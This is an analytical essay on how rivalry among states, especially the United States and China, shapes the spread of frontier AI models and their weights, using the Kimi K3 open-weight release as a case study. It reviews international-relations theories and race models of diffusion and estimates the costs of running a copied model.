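# How rivalry among states affects the spread of advanced AI models and their weights

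## What spreads, by which routes, and what counts as multipolar

A small number of companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese, build the most capable AI models, usually called frontier models. Other developers then learn the methods behind them, imitate their behaviour or download finished models of similar strength, often within months. Both governments treat AI as a contest between states, and that rivalry could speed or slow the spread. States copy rivals' technology when they fear it, and companies that have fallen behind sometimes give their models away. But leading companies have reason to hide their work, and their governments can forbid exports.

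Kimi K3 shows how these pressures interact. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, opened the model to users of its website and apps on 16 July 2026. In its announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), the company said the model had 2.8 trillion parameters, acknowledged that it still trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol, and promised to release the weights by 27 July. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, though its training data and code may stay private. Moonshot released K3's weights on time. Willison (2026), a programmer who follows model releases, found that the download was 1.56 terabytes and that seven companies were already selling access to K3 through one online marketplace.

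American export controls had left Chinese developers short of advanced chips. Krywko (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models*, reported that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after launching K3 because it had run out of capacity. Because the weights were public, other companies could serve the demand on their own machines. The day after the launch, President Xi Jinping urged a conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source" (The Wire China, 2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, responded by claiming that Moonshot had trained K3 on the outputs of Fable and had used Nvidia's newest chips in Thailand, according to NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI*.

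A Moonshot employee replied that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, which left about two weeks to train a new model (Shen 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). Dawn's *China's Moonshot unveils world's 'largest' open AI model, Kimi K3* reports that the US government had abruptly withdrawn Fable a month before K3 appeared. Some customers presumably had it before July, then, which weakens the employee's reply. Kratsios offered no public evidence for his claim.

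Moonshot also had Chinese competitors. Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) and MiniMax were releasing stronger models in quick succession, and Dawn reported that their shares fell by 21.9 and 13.8 per cent, respectively, on the news of K3. Companies can also decide to publish weights without being prompted by a hostile foreign government. Meta did so with Llama in 2023, and the American start-up Thinking Machines released an open-weight model the day before K3's launch.

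### Methods, know-how, weights and access

Diffusion is the spread of a method, a model or an ability from those who first had it to others. Adoption means putting it to use. From 27 July, anyone with a fast connection and a large disk could download K3, but Moonshot AI recommends running it on 64 or more linked AI chips, so most of these people will never run it themselves. They may still adopt it through a company that has the chips.

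Published methods are the easiest of these things to pass on. Moonshot has described two changes to how information moves through K3's layers. It says that these changes, together with better training and data recipes, make K3 about 2.5 times as efficient at turning computing power into performance as its model from a year earlier. A reader of the technical report who has chips, data and engineers can try the same changes in their own model, and Moonshot cannot withdraw the published methods. Methods can also spread through a released model. NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations*, an older analysis by a US Commerce Department agency, cites a think tank's comment that leading Chinese laboratories had used the architecture and training process of Meta's Llama to train models that performed about as well.

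Know-how is what a developer has learned but not published, such as how to filter the data, which training runs failed and why, and how to keep thousands of chips working together for months. Whoever obtains it can avoid expensive mistakes. Its value is hard to measure from outside, but *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) suggests that Meta has struggled to reach the frontier, despite abundant chips and data, partly because it lacked enough leading researchers. Engineers who leave a company take what they remember with them, even if they are bound to secrecy, although this knowledge becomes outdated quickly because methods change every year.

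Anyone who receives a model's weights can run it in private, adapt it to a new purpose and make further copies, and NTIA points out that the original developer cannot tell when or how they use it. A licence gives the developer some legal hold. Willison notes that Moonshot's licence requires a separate agreement from any company that sells models as a service and takes more than 20 million dollars in revenue over twelve months. That may bind a cloud provider, which has lawyers and could lose customers, but it will not stop a foreign ministry or an army. Weights alone, however, do not show how to build the next model. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Krywko that "open weight" and "open source" are different things, since a developer can publish the weights and withhold the training data and history.

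Access as a service gives the receiver the least, and the owner can withdraw it. For the eleven days before the weights came out, developers could send K3 questions and tasks but could not inspect, modify or run it themselves, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). OpenAI was able to cut off state-affiliated hackers who were using its models because the models ran on machines it controlled. But a customer who has saved a million answers still has them after the account closes.

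Seven routes carry these things from one developer or country to another:

- Publication: a developer describes its methods in a paper or technical report.
- Independent rediscovery: another team finds the same method by itself, sometimes helped by the bare knowledge that it can be done.
- Open release: the developer posts the weights for anyone to download.
- Distillation: a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher), and so acquires some of the teacher's abilities without its weights.
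- Theft: an intruder or an insider copies weights, code or documents that the owner meant to keep.
- Movement of researchers: people change employer or country and take their know-how with them.
- Sale of access: the owner runs the model on machines it controls and charges for the answers.

One release can use several routes. Moonshot published K3's weights and technical report along with some of the software it uses to run models efficiently, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). Selling access to a model also exposes it to distillation, because a copyist can send it questions just as a paying customer does. It is seldom possible to tell from a finished model how its maker learned to build it. An independent British test found K3 far behind frontier models in cyber skills, and The Decoder treats this, together with its weaker mathematics,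 as a possible sign of distillation. But a model might show the same pattern if its developers had worked alone and concentrated on office tasks.

### Number, evenness and intensity

A multipolar system has several states or programmes of comparable strength, rather than one or two that dominate. The definition does not cover how intensely they compete, but writers who blame "multipolar competition" for some effect often mean that the intensity of the rivalry caused it.

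These properties can change separately. A third frontier programme, such as the partnership of middle-sized powers that Abecassis and colleagues propose, would raise the number. If China's own chip industry caught up, the number would stay at two, but the two states would be more evenly matched. Intensity changed on its own in 2026. In January the United States approved sales to China of the H200, one of Nvidia's top chips, according to 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that publishes on AI risk, although Beijing told its companies to hold off buying. In November a new American rule extended chip controls to overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). The same two states led the field in both months.

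The count also depends on whether it covers states or companies. There are close to two rival states, since the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated computing power used to train frontier models in the database that Poleg charts. Many more companies compete, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in America and Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. A new Chinese developer doesn't change the number of rival states, but it adds another possible publisher of weights. If weights then spread faster, a study that counted only states would miss the cause or wrongly attribute the faster spread to tension between Washington and Beijing.

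### How computing power is divided

Computing power is the usual measure of national strength in AI, partly because analysts can count chips and governments can control them. Estimates of the American lead over China differ widely. Abecassis and colleagues give the United States about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent, which is a lead of five to one. 80,000 Hours puts the lead at roughly sixteen to one.

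The 75 per cent figure comes from an estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, of how much performance the chip clusters in each country could deliver in May 2025. Epoch's data cover only about 10 to 20 per cent of the world's clusters by performance, according to the website *US vs China*, which reproduces them. The counts are therefore small. For October 2025, Abecassis and colleagues show 1,079,000 H100-equivalents (each the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip) in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the rest of the G7. These add up to about 1.4 million, whereas Stanford HAI (2026), the university's AI institute, puts the world total at 17.1 million. Shares from such a sample are right only if the missing clusters are divided between countries in the same way as the known ones, but owners in one country may well be more secretive than in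 another. The sample is also unstable. A count from the same Epoch dataset for March 2025, two months before the five-to-one estimate, has 850,000 H100-equivalents in the United States and 110,000 in China, a ratio of nearly eight to one.

Some of the gap between five and sixteen may be real growth. The estimate from 80,000 Hours dates from late 2026, and the same account puts American production of AI computing power at about 50 times China's, so the American share should have risen in the meantime. The unit also matters. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China at around 11 per cent of the world total, measured in gigawatts of electrical power. If Chinese chips do less work per watt than American ones, China's share of actual computation is smaller.

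Estimates of a country's computing power also depend on whether chips are counted by where they are or by who controls or uses them. Epoch sorted clusters by the country they stand in, while Abecassis and colleagues write of capacity that the United States "controls". In 2025, according to 80,000 Hours, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases that each held 15 hard drives, to train a model on about 300 rented servers and fly home with it. A count by use would assign those servers to China rather than Malaysia. The choice of method determines where nearly all of Moonshot's computing power is counted, because the company rents what it trains on and prefers foreign suppliers, as a person with knowledge of its operations told Reuters in a report carried as The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Epoch now also keeps a database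 of chip imports built from customs and production records, listed under Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The database should improve the estimates by location but will not show who is renting the chips.

A standard index of concentration shows how much the disagreement matters. The effective number of rivals is one divided by the sum of their squared shares, so two equal powers give 2. Counting only the United States and China, a five-to-one lead in chips gives about 1.4, and a sixteen-to-one lead gives about 1.1, which is hardly distinguishable from a single dominant power. Yet Abecassis and colleagues call the present structure bipolar, which is reasonable for models, since the best Chinese systems trail the American ones by months. A claim about multipolarity therefore has to specify whether it refers to chips or models.

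National totals also overstate what goes into frontier models. According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. But most AI computing power probably does not go to frontier developers, and instead runs other companies' models and serves customers.

### The comparison the question needs

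We can attribute the spread of K3's abilities to rivalry only if we know how fast the same abilities would have spread with fewer rivals or with calmer relations, which are separate counterfactuals. Without the Chinese developers, nobody would have released K3, though an American company might have published something similar later. If those developers existed but relations were calmer, Moonshot could have bought the chips it wanted. It might then have built K3 sooner, served every customer itself and kept the weights private, in which case calmer relations would have sped up the model's development but slowed the spread of its weights.

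Some spread would happen whatever the state of relations between the United States and China, because a given level of ability keeps getting cheaper to reach. Stanford HAI cites OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4 but matches it on several tests because its training data was carefully selected. Such improvements help developers who can afford only small models.

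The restrictions of late 2026 offer the closest thing to a real comparison, because the rivals stay the same while the controls tighten. The same person told Reuters, as The Business Times reported, that Moonshot has lately left about six months between major releases and expects to leave twelve or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. But this is a forecast from one unnamed source, and the complete cut-off it assumes may never come. The Commerce Department will review applications case by case, and VOA reports that operators already renting to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission. The forecast also concerns how fast a follower builds new models, and K3's existing weights remain in circulation under any version of the rule.

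The contrast is also harder to interpret because Anthropic and OpenAI were making distillation more difficult over the same months. One of Reuters' sources blamed their safeguards for part of the delay to Z.ai's next flagship model. The two companies would have a commercial reason to stop copying even if every copier were American, so the delay is poor evidence about rivalry between states. Moonshot, which denies that K3's gains came from distillation, has reportedly responded to the safeguards by distilling from Google and Meta models. If so, the number of leading companies affects how capabilities spread, separately from any hostility between governments, because a follower shut out by two of them could turn to two others.

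## Theories of how rivalry changes the spread of technology

Scholars of international relations have written mostly about why states want their rivals' technology. Theories of why owners guard their technology or give it away come largely from economists and from researchers who fear that an AI race would be dangerous.

### Why states copy their rivals

Kenneth Waltz set out the standard account of imitation in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). No higher authority protects states from one another, so each must provide for its own security. If one develops a better weapon or way to run an army, the others have to match it or risk defeat. Some governments copy deliberately, while others copy only after losing wars or influence, and over time the surviving contenders come to resemble the most successful.

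This mechanism can work with only two rivals. With two great powers, each government has one opponent to watch and no ally large enough to make up for a weakness, which is a reason to expect them to imitate each other closely. Waltz (2000) later wrote that competition among several powers is more complicated because governments are less certain of one another's strength. That uncertainty could speed up copying if a government tries to guard against every rival at once, or slow it if the government cannot tell whose methods are working.

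Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, expect technology to spread faster when power is distributed more evenly among states. A new technology harms people whose money or skills are tied to the old one, and those people lobby against it. Their government can help them without a ban, by granting a monopoly, restricting imports or setting a safety standard that the newcomer cannot meet. Milner and Solstad cite an estimate by the economists Comin and Hobijn that such lobbying accounts for half of the observed variation in how technologies spread. A leader who faces no danger from abroad has little reason to overrule the lobbies. On this theory, when many states have comparable power, all of them have more to fear from falling behind, so more of their leaders will overrule the lobbies. Stalin made this argument in 1931, when he said that the Soviet Union was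 50 or 100 years behind the advanced countries and had ten years to catch up. Milner and Solstad's data on two centuries of technology fit the theory.

Mark Zachary Taylor, a political scientist, calls the underlying condition "creative insecurity". According to a summary by Georgia Tech, where he works, innovation should be faster in countries whose external threats outweigh their domestic tensions. A badly threatened government may therefore still do little if it fears its own population or elites more. The theory concerns the intensity of rivalry, since a single threatening neighbour can be enough. Because it is a theory of invention, it is harder to apply to the spread of technology. A threatened government might copy its rival, but it might instead fund its own laboratories to find another way, in which case the ability would spread by rediscovery and the rival's methods would not spread.

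China may not fit the theory that threats drive states to innovate. According to Georgia Tech, Daniel Aum and Fei-Ling Wang first hypothesized that China innovates defensively, in response to military, economic and diplomatic threats, but then proposed a different motive, "creative ambition". If fear drives a government to acquire foreign technology, reassurance should weaken its efforts, whereas an ambitious government would continue even after relations improved.

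All of these theories treat the state as the decision-maker. Drezner (2019), in *Technological change and international relations*, argues that the relation between technology and world politics depends partly on how much the public sector drives the innovation. In AI, a government that fears its rival has to act through private companies, whose plans may differ from its own, by subsidising them, buying from them or helping them get chips.

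### What limits copying

A state may badly want a rival's technology but be unable to adopt it. In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz (2010) argues that a state needs both the money to buy or build the technology and an organisation that can change its recruiting, training and operations to suit it. Under what he calls adoption-capacity theory, the more money or organisational change an innovation requires, the fewer states will adopt it and the longer they will take.

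Horowitz's cases show that the financial and organisational requirements vary separately. Aircraft carriers are expensive and very hard to operate. Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of *The Diffusion of Military Power* notes that most countries chose to counter them with submarines and anti-ship missiles instead of building their own. Nuclear weapons were expensive but required less organisational change from the armed forces that received them. Suicide bombing costs little, yet older groups such as the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA did not adopt it, which Horowitz attributes to the organisational change it required.

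Waltz and Horowitz both expect a threatened state to respond, but Waltz expected emulation to come quickly, while Horowitz expects it only from states that are able to copy. He expects the rest to look for an ally, find a cheaper counter or drop out of the competition. Fiercer rivalry should therefore have its largest effect on states that are almost able to copy, because extra money or political will can make up the difference. A state that is far from able to build a carrier may be just as frightened, but it still won't acquire one.

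Organisational limits can also hold back the state that invented the technology. The Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier but valued it mainly as a base for planes that spotted targets for battleships. The United States and Japan had invested less in battleships and saw that carriers could strike on their own. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, infers that the leading military power, now the United States, runs the greatest risk of missing a disruptive use of AI.

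An organisation's capacity for change is hard to measure before the organisation has tried to change. Critics writing in H-Diplo/ISSF object that Horowitz measured it in terrorist groups by their age, and argue that size would be a better measure. If analysts can choose the measure, they can fit the theory to many outcomes after the fact. The financial half of the theory is easier to test, since analysts can at least estimate what an aircraft carrier or a training run costs.

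For AI, Horowitz separated the cost of making a system from the cost of copying it. Training takes a great deal of computing power, but a finished system is software and takes far less to run. If computing power kept getting cheaper, he expected countries with strong technology companies to soon build similar systems themselves. If training stayed too expensive for companies in most countries, he expected AI to spread only through trade, agreements between governments, or espionage. Kimi K3 fits neither scenario well. Most countries still cannot train such a model, but Moonshot published the weights, so others can use it without paying to train it. Horowitz recognized that open-source development would speed the spread, and gave Google's release of its TensorFlow software as an example, but TensorFlow was a tool for building models, while K3 is a finished model.

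Horowitz also expected commercial technologies to spread faster than purely military ones. Armies used railways, but merchants wanted them too, and many countries built dense networks before any one army could gain a lasting advantage. Software that coordinates a whole battle has no obvious civilian buyer, so a rival would have to steal it or reconstruct it from what could be observed. Horowitz was writing about narrow systems, each built for one task. Today's frontier models do many tasks, so more of their military value is contained in a commercial product, which should speed their spread.

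He concludes that governments will race if AI spreads slowly, because a small lead could last, and also if it spreads quickly, to avoid falling behind. The speed of diffusion can therefore change the intensity of rivalry, so a correlation between the two would not show which caused the other.

### Why leaders hide their work

Economists call ideas and software non-rival goods because one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. Once an algorithm is public, its inventor cannot charge much for it. Secrecy lets the inventor charge more for a time, and the prospect of that income gives companies a reason to fund research. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, traces this trade-off to the economist Joseph Schumpeter. Openness spreads existing techniques faster, but requiring every company to be open might reduce investment in new ones.

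Companies nevertheless had good reasons to publish, several of which Bostrom lists. Doing original research in the open keeps a company's staff able to understand and use other people's discoveries. The company often has a head start anyway, because copying takes time. Most importantly, talented researchers want their peers to see their work, so a secretive laboratory finds it harder to hire them. When Bostrom wrote, researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences. Chatham House, looking back, describes open-source approaches as still seemingly on the rise in 2017. Leading companies shared less as the models became more valuable, as one would expect from the economic argument even without a foreign rival.

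Bostrom was more concerned about a race to build very powerful AI. He argued that openness about code and science would narrow the gaps between competitors, and that a developer with a small lead could lose it by taking time for safety measures. But he thought openness about safety techniques and goals was plausibly beneficial in both the short and the long term.

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a formal model of this reasoning. Several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random from a range, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. A team receives 1 if it wins without a disaster, 0 if anyone causes one, and 1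 − *e* if another team wins safely, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's safe victory is as bad for it as a disaster.

When all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leading team's level of safety equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity between teams, *e*, up to a maximum of 1. If it took any more care, the second team would do better by cutting its own precautions and overtaking it. Suppose that each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 and that enmity is total (*e* = 1). With two teams, the average lead is one third, so average safety is also one third. With five teams, both are one sixth. If enmity among the five falls by half, average safety returns to about one third. In this version of the model, five moderately hostile teams are about as dangerous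 as two bitter enemies, and a government could reduce the danger by lowering either the number of teams or the hostility between them.

Adding teams always raises the risk when every team's capability is public, or when no team knows any capability, including its own. When each team knows only its own capability, adding teams raises the risk if cutting corners decides the race, but can lower it if skill does, because the winner of a large field is likely to be very capable and can be careful and still win. The risk is lowest when the teams know nothing about capabilities, and it generally rises as they learn more, because two teams that know they are closely matched have the strongest reason to cut corners.

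In this model, capabilities are fixed at the start and no team can publish, copy or steal, so technology does not spread. Two added assumptions make the model relevant to diffusion. The first is that publication would narrow the leader's margin, which gives a leader that wants time for safety a reason for secrecy beyond profit. The second is that protecting weights is a precaution that takes time. If more teams or more enmity leave less room for precautions, they should also leave weights less well guarded, so a fierce race could make developers publish less while also protecting less against theft. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) judge that blocking every avenue of espionage by a superpower could take years of extreme focus and would drive away foreign researchers on whom American companies depend. This gives some support to the second assumption.

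A more recent model, Clancy and Naugle's *AI Sovereignty* (2026), diagrams how two states compete for chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers. A threat from one state leads the other to invest more, and each may try to damage the other's supplies. A state can also use foreign AI models, which lets it grow past its own limits but makes it dependent on others. The diagram is qualitative, so it gives no rates. It treats foreign models as a resource that a state may or may not be able to obtain. It too leaves out the decision to publish, so it does not explain why owners would give their models away.

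### Why followers give models away

A developer that trails the frontier has less to lose by publishing its model's weights. Customers who want the best model will pay the leader, and those who want a cheap one can choose among several followers, so secrecy may protect little income. Publishing can also put pressure on the leader's prices, because customers can run a slightly weaker model for little more than the cost of the machines. It can attract users who would never have opened an account with an unfamiliar company. And if enough programmers build their tools around the follower's model, its formats become a standard and its next release already has likely users.

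In Bostrom's general account of this motive, a company can profit from giving away an idea if it owns something else that the idea makes more valuable, as when a software company gives away a program and sells technical support. Moonshot also tries to keep part of the direct income through its licence terms for large resellers.

The number of competitors and the intensity of rivalry between states can each change a follower's decision about whether to publish its model, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a follower would earn 10 by keeping its model private. If it published, it would keep 4 of that and gain 3 from new users, for a total of 7, so it stays closed. Now suppose publication would cost the leading foreign company 8, and the follower's government, out of hostility to the other state, values each unit of that loss at half a unit of gain and pays the follower 4 to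 publish. Publishing is then worth 11, so the follower publishes. A second follower could also change the decision, even without hostility between the states. If that company had already published a similar model, the first might earn only 4 by staying closed. If it published, it would keep 1.6 of that and still gain 3 from new users, for a total of 4.6, so it would do better by publishing.

The motive to publish should weaken as a follower catches up. A company with the best model can charge for it, and publishing it would lower the price the company could charge. The theory therefore predicts that developers will close their models as they approach the lead, regardless of what they say about openness while they are behind.

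Free models may also leave less to copy later. Bostrom cites an economic growth model by Gilles Saint-Paul in which an inventor who gives work away can, under some conditions, slow growth by displacing a larger amount of commercial research. If open models cut the leader's income enough, it will train fewer expensive successors. Existing abilities would then spread quickly, but new ones would arrive more slowly. A government could cancel this effect by paying the leader to keep training new models, and rivalry makes such payments more likely.

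### Why two holders may withhold what many would leak

Two dominant powers can compete bitterly and still share an interest in keeping a dangerous ability from everyone else. Both already have the ability, so publishing it gives neither anything new, and it could arm terrorists or hostile small states that threaten both. Hendrycks and his co-authors base their case for nonproliferation on this shared interest, and point out that the United States worked with both the Soviet Union and China to limit the spread of nuclear, biological and chemical arms out of self-preservation.

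They consider public release worse than theft by a rival superpower. A rival that steals weights has its own reasons to guard them, but nobody can recall weights that a developer has posted. So they propose security good enough to stop terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders, and an international ban on releasing the weights of any model that matches an expert virologist. They do not expect the powers to stop spying on each other. Under their proposal, states deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it, and stealing weights is one of the milder steps on the ladder of escalation. Two governments might therefore steal weights from each other while cooperating to keep them from third parties.

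The number of holders matters because the more there are, the smaller the share of the harm each one bears. Suppose, again as an illustration, that publishing a dangerous model would do 10 units of harm, divided equally among the holders, and would gain the publisher 3. With two holders, each would suffer 5 units of harm if the model were published, so both would keep it private. With five, each would suffer only 2, so any of them would benefit from publishing, even though the group would lose far more than the publisher gained. Two holders can also monitor each other more easily, and if a model leaks, each knows whom to suspect.

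An agreement between the two dominant states to withhold dangerous models could break down in several ways. One of the two is usually behind, which gives its companies a motive to publish their models. As costs fall, a developer outside the agreement can build equally capable models. The parties would also have to agree on which models are too dangerous to release, which is difficult because many useful models contain some knowledge of biology or hacking. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) proposes an "AI cartel" that would distinguish military from civilian uses, and it presents the choice between competition and collusion as a dilemma. The word "cartel" fits because withholding dangerous models could also protect the income of the companies that hold them.

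Hendrycks and colleagues call their plan the "Multipolar Strategy", although it is most likely to produce restraint when there are few powers. A world with ten frontier programmes would be more multipolar, but a ban would be much harder to enforce.

### How the number of holders changes the odds of a leak

The more holders a capability has, the more likely it is that at least one will release or lose it, even if nobody's motives change. As an illustration, if each of *n* holders independently does so with probability *p* in a given year, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 20 per cent, the result is 20 per cent with one holder, 36 per cent with two and 67 per cent with five. To bring the risk with five holders back to 20 per cent, secrecy would have to cut each holder's risk to about 4.4 per cent.

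The average wait for the first leak falls from five years with one holder to 2.8 years with two and 1.5 with five. If some holders are more careless than others, they account for most of the combined risk. Four holders with a risk of 1 per cent each and a fifth with a risk of 20 per cent have a combined risk of 23 per cent, barely more than the fifth alone. Counting holders can therefore be misleading, because a new developer that publishes everything changes the odds far more than several that publish nothing.

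Real holders' risks of a leak are not independent. Holders may use the same cloud company or security software, so one break-in could expose several at once. If each holder's own risk stays the same, these links make the chance of at least one leak lower than the formula gives, because the leaks tend to fall in the same years.

Holders also react to one another, which can raise or lower *p*. A holder that fears its rivals may spend more on security and publish less. But its secret is worth less when others hold it too. Suppose that one holder never leaks and each of the others has the 20 per cent risk. With one other holder, the secret survives for five years on average. With four others, it survives for about 1.7 years, which makes expensive security less worthwhile. If five holders responded by relaxing their security, and each one's risk rose to 30 per cent, the combined risk would reach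 83 per cent. The follower's motive also raises *p*, since a developer that expects a competitor to publish next month gains attention by publishing now.

After the first public release, the others have little left to protect, so releases should come in clusters. The formula counts only the first release, and it does not distinguish between a model stolen by one foreign agency and one that anyone can download. An estimate for AI would need separate probabilities for theft and public release, because rivalry between states probably raises the risk of theft, whatever its effect on the risk of public release.

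### Predictions that separate the theories

The theories disagree about what should happen when more rivals appear and when existing rivals become more hostile.

| Theory | More rivals | More hostile rivals | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation (Waltz) | No clear direction | Faster copying of whatever works | Threatened states see a rival's success, could copy it, and do not |
| Systemic competition (Milner and Solstad) | Faster adoption in many countries at once, if power becomes less concentrated | Faster adoption, if leaders fear falling behind | Technologies spread no faster when power is less concentrated |
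| Creative insecurity (Taylor) | No effect unless the threat grows | More innovation where threats exceed domestic tensions | Secure states innovate as fast as threatened ones |
| Adoption capacity (Horowitz) | More copying only if the newcomers have the means | More copying by states near the threshold, more alliances and cheap counters by the rest | Poor or rigid states adopt costly, disruptive technologies as early as others |
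| Follower's openness | More open releases | More open releases if governments reward them | Developers go on publishing their best models after taking the lead |
| Joint restraint | More leaks to third parties | More theft between the powers, but little release of dangerous abilities | Two dominant holders publish such abilities |

All of the theories predict that technology spreads faster as costs fall, so a rise in copying over time is not by itself evidence for any of them. A fairer test would compare abilities that became cheaper at the same rate and see which ones states copied first. Waltz would expect rivals to copy the militarily useful ones first. Horowitz would expect abilities with civilian buyers to spread faster and purely military ones to lag, even between bitter enemies.

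The route by which a technology spreads is also evidence of why it spreads. If fear drives the spread, each state should mostly copy what its main opponent has. An openly released model can spread in any direction, because allies, enemies and bystanders can all download the same file on the same day. A sudden rise in the use of a Chinese model in countries that have no quarrel with the United States would be evidence for the follower's motive or for low cost, but not much evidence for or against imitation under threat.

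## Why model weights spread differently from weapons and machines

Fighter aircraft, unlike model weights, cannot be downloaded, and a state that steals the plans for one may still fail to build it. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue that growing complexity has made advanced weapons much harder to imitate. Their argument challenges what scholars of international relations have generally assumed, that rising states enjoy an "advantage of backwardness" because they can use research that others have already paid for. Imperial Germany built a battleship comparable to Britain's Dreadnought, but a century later China struggled to match American stealth fighters despite foreign investment, trade and extensive espionage.

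Copying a weapon now requires a far more advanced industrial base than it once did. It also requires tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that nobody has fully written down. In a modern weapons programme, thousands of people each hold a piece of that knowledge. In an interview with Gady (2019), *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*, Mauro Gilli explained that stolen designs may be out of date or may leave out how to make a material. Tiny errors can be catastrophic, such as an impurity in a turbine blade or a cooling hole that is slightly too wide or too narrow. A part that works in one aircraft may corrode in another because it sits next to a different metal.

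China had worked on turbofan engines since the 1980s and had spent more than $20 billion on aircraft engines in the decade before the interview, yet Gilli said that its most advanced engines still exploded in ground tests. That evidence is seven years old, and he claimed only that imitation had become much harder, not impossible. Espionage may help most near the end of a project. The Gillis wrote in The Washington Post that engineers on the American F-117 stealth aircraft estimated that the last 10 per cent of the work accounted for 40 per cent of the cost. A state at that stage might therefore gain a great deal from one missing detail.

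Political scientists objected that a sufficiently determined state will manage to copy what it wants. Mauro Gilli replied that some production skills take long experience to acquire, however much a country wants them. If he is right, fiercer rivalry speeds up copying less than Waltz's theory of imitation suggests. Horowitz's theory of adoption capacity already covered states that lack the money or organisation to copy. The Gillis add that states can also lack experience, which a government cannot quickly buy or create by order.

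### Training a model and copying one

Training a frontier model fits this argument fairly well. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, warn that a large supply of chips does not guarantee a powerful model, because big training runs are difficult to engineer and need talented researchers. For instance, as a developer splits a run across more chips, bottlenecks leave more of them idle. Pilz and colleagues add that, by 2023, efficiency improvements were spreading mainly through employees who changed companies.

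Mistakes in training an AI model are probably less destructive and easier to correct than mistakes in building a jet engine. A poor mixture of data usually just produces a weaker model. A team can test many ideas on small models before it pays for a large one, and if a run goes wrong, the team can restart it from a saved copy. Teams still need experience, but these differences should make it cheaper to acquire.

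Copying finished weights requires almost none of this know-how because the file already contains the results of the developer's work. Each copy is identical to the original. Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes take about three and a half hours to transfer over a one-gigabit connection. Someone who steals weights can make as many copies as they have machines to run them on, while someone who steals an aircraft has only one.

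### What it takes to run a copy

K3 stores most of its 2.8 trillion parameters at four bits, or half a byte, each. At that size the weights would fill 1.4 terabytes. The actual files are about 11 per cent larger, probably because they include scaling factors and some layers stored more precisely. Holding them in memory takes at least 20 processors with 80 gigabytes each. The processors also need memory for the text they are working on.

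K3's design reduces the computation needed to run it, but not the memory. Moonshot AI divided most of the model into 896 "experts", and the model uses only 16 of them for each token (a fragment of a word). About 104 billion parameters are active for each token, less than 4 per cent of the total. But the next token may require different experts, so the whole model has to stay in memory.

Moonshot AI's model Kimi K3 barely fits on one Nvidia machine with eight B300 chips and needs at least 16 chips of the B200 generation, according to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the team behind vLLM, a free program for running models. Nvidia's page for the model lists 32 of the older H200 chips for a single copy. Hyperstack, which rents out AI chips, ran K3 for $64 an hour at spot prices, which apply to spare capacity that the provider can take back. Running it all year at that rate would cost about $560,000.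 A government department or a well-funded criminal group could pay that, but a thousand such installations would cost about $560 million a year, if that much spare capacity existed.

Small users who run K3 themselves also pay more for each answer. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) gives K3's hosted price as $3 per million tokens of input and $15 per million of output, and notes that K3, unlike R1, was not priced as a discount substitute. Ignoring the charge for input, an operator paying $64 an hour would have to produce almost 1,200 tokens a second to match that price. The vLLM team measured 118 tokens a second for a single user on 16 chips, or 370 with a small helper model that guesses several tokens ahead for K3 to check. At those speeds, a lone user would pay roughly three to ten times the hosted price. An operator can get close to the hosted price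 only by serving many people at once, so most holders of the weights have a reason to buy answers from a large provider instead.

Running a model takes know-how too, but programmers can write much of it down as software. Most of K3's layers keep a running summary of the text instead of a record of every token, so the vLLM team had to redesign how its program saves and reuses past work. Moonshot published fast code for these layers, an independent programmer improved it for Nvidia's H100, and the vLLM team checked his changes on newer chips within a day. Anyone can now start K3 with one command. In an aircraft programme, by contrast, much of the equivalent knowledge would stay with the people who build and maintain the aircraft.

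A thief who takes the weights of a closed model gets none of this public help. If the design is unusual, the thief also has to steal the software that runs it or write a replacement, so a stolen model may be harder to use than an open one of the same size. Getting it to run is still much easier than training an equivalent model.

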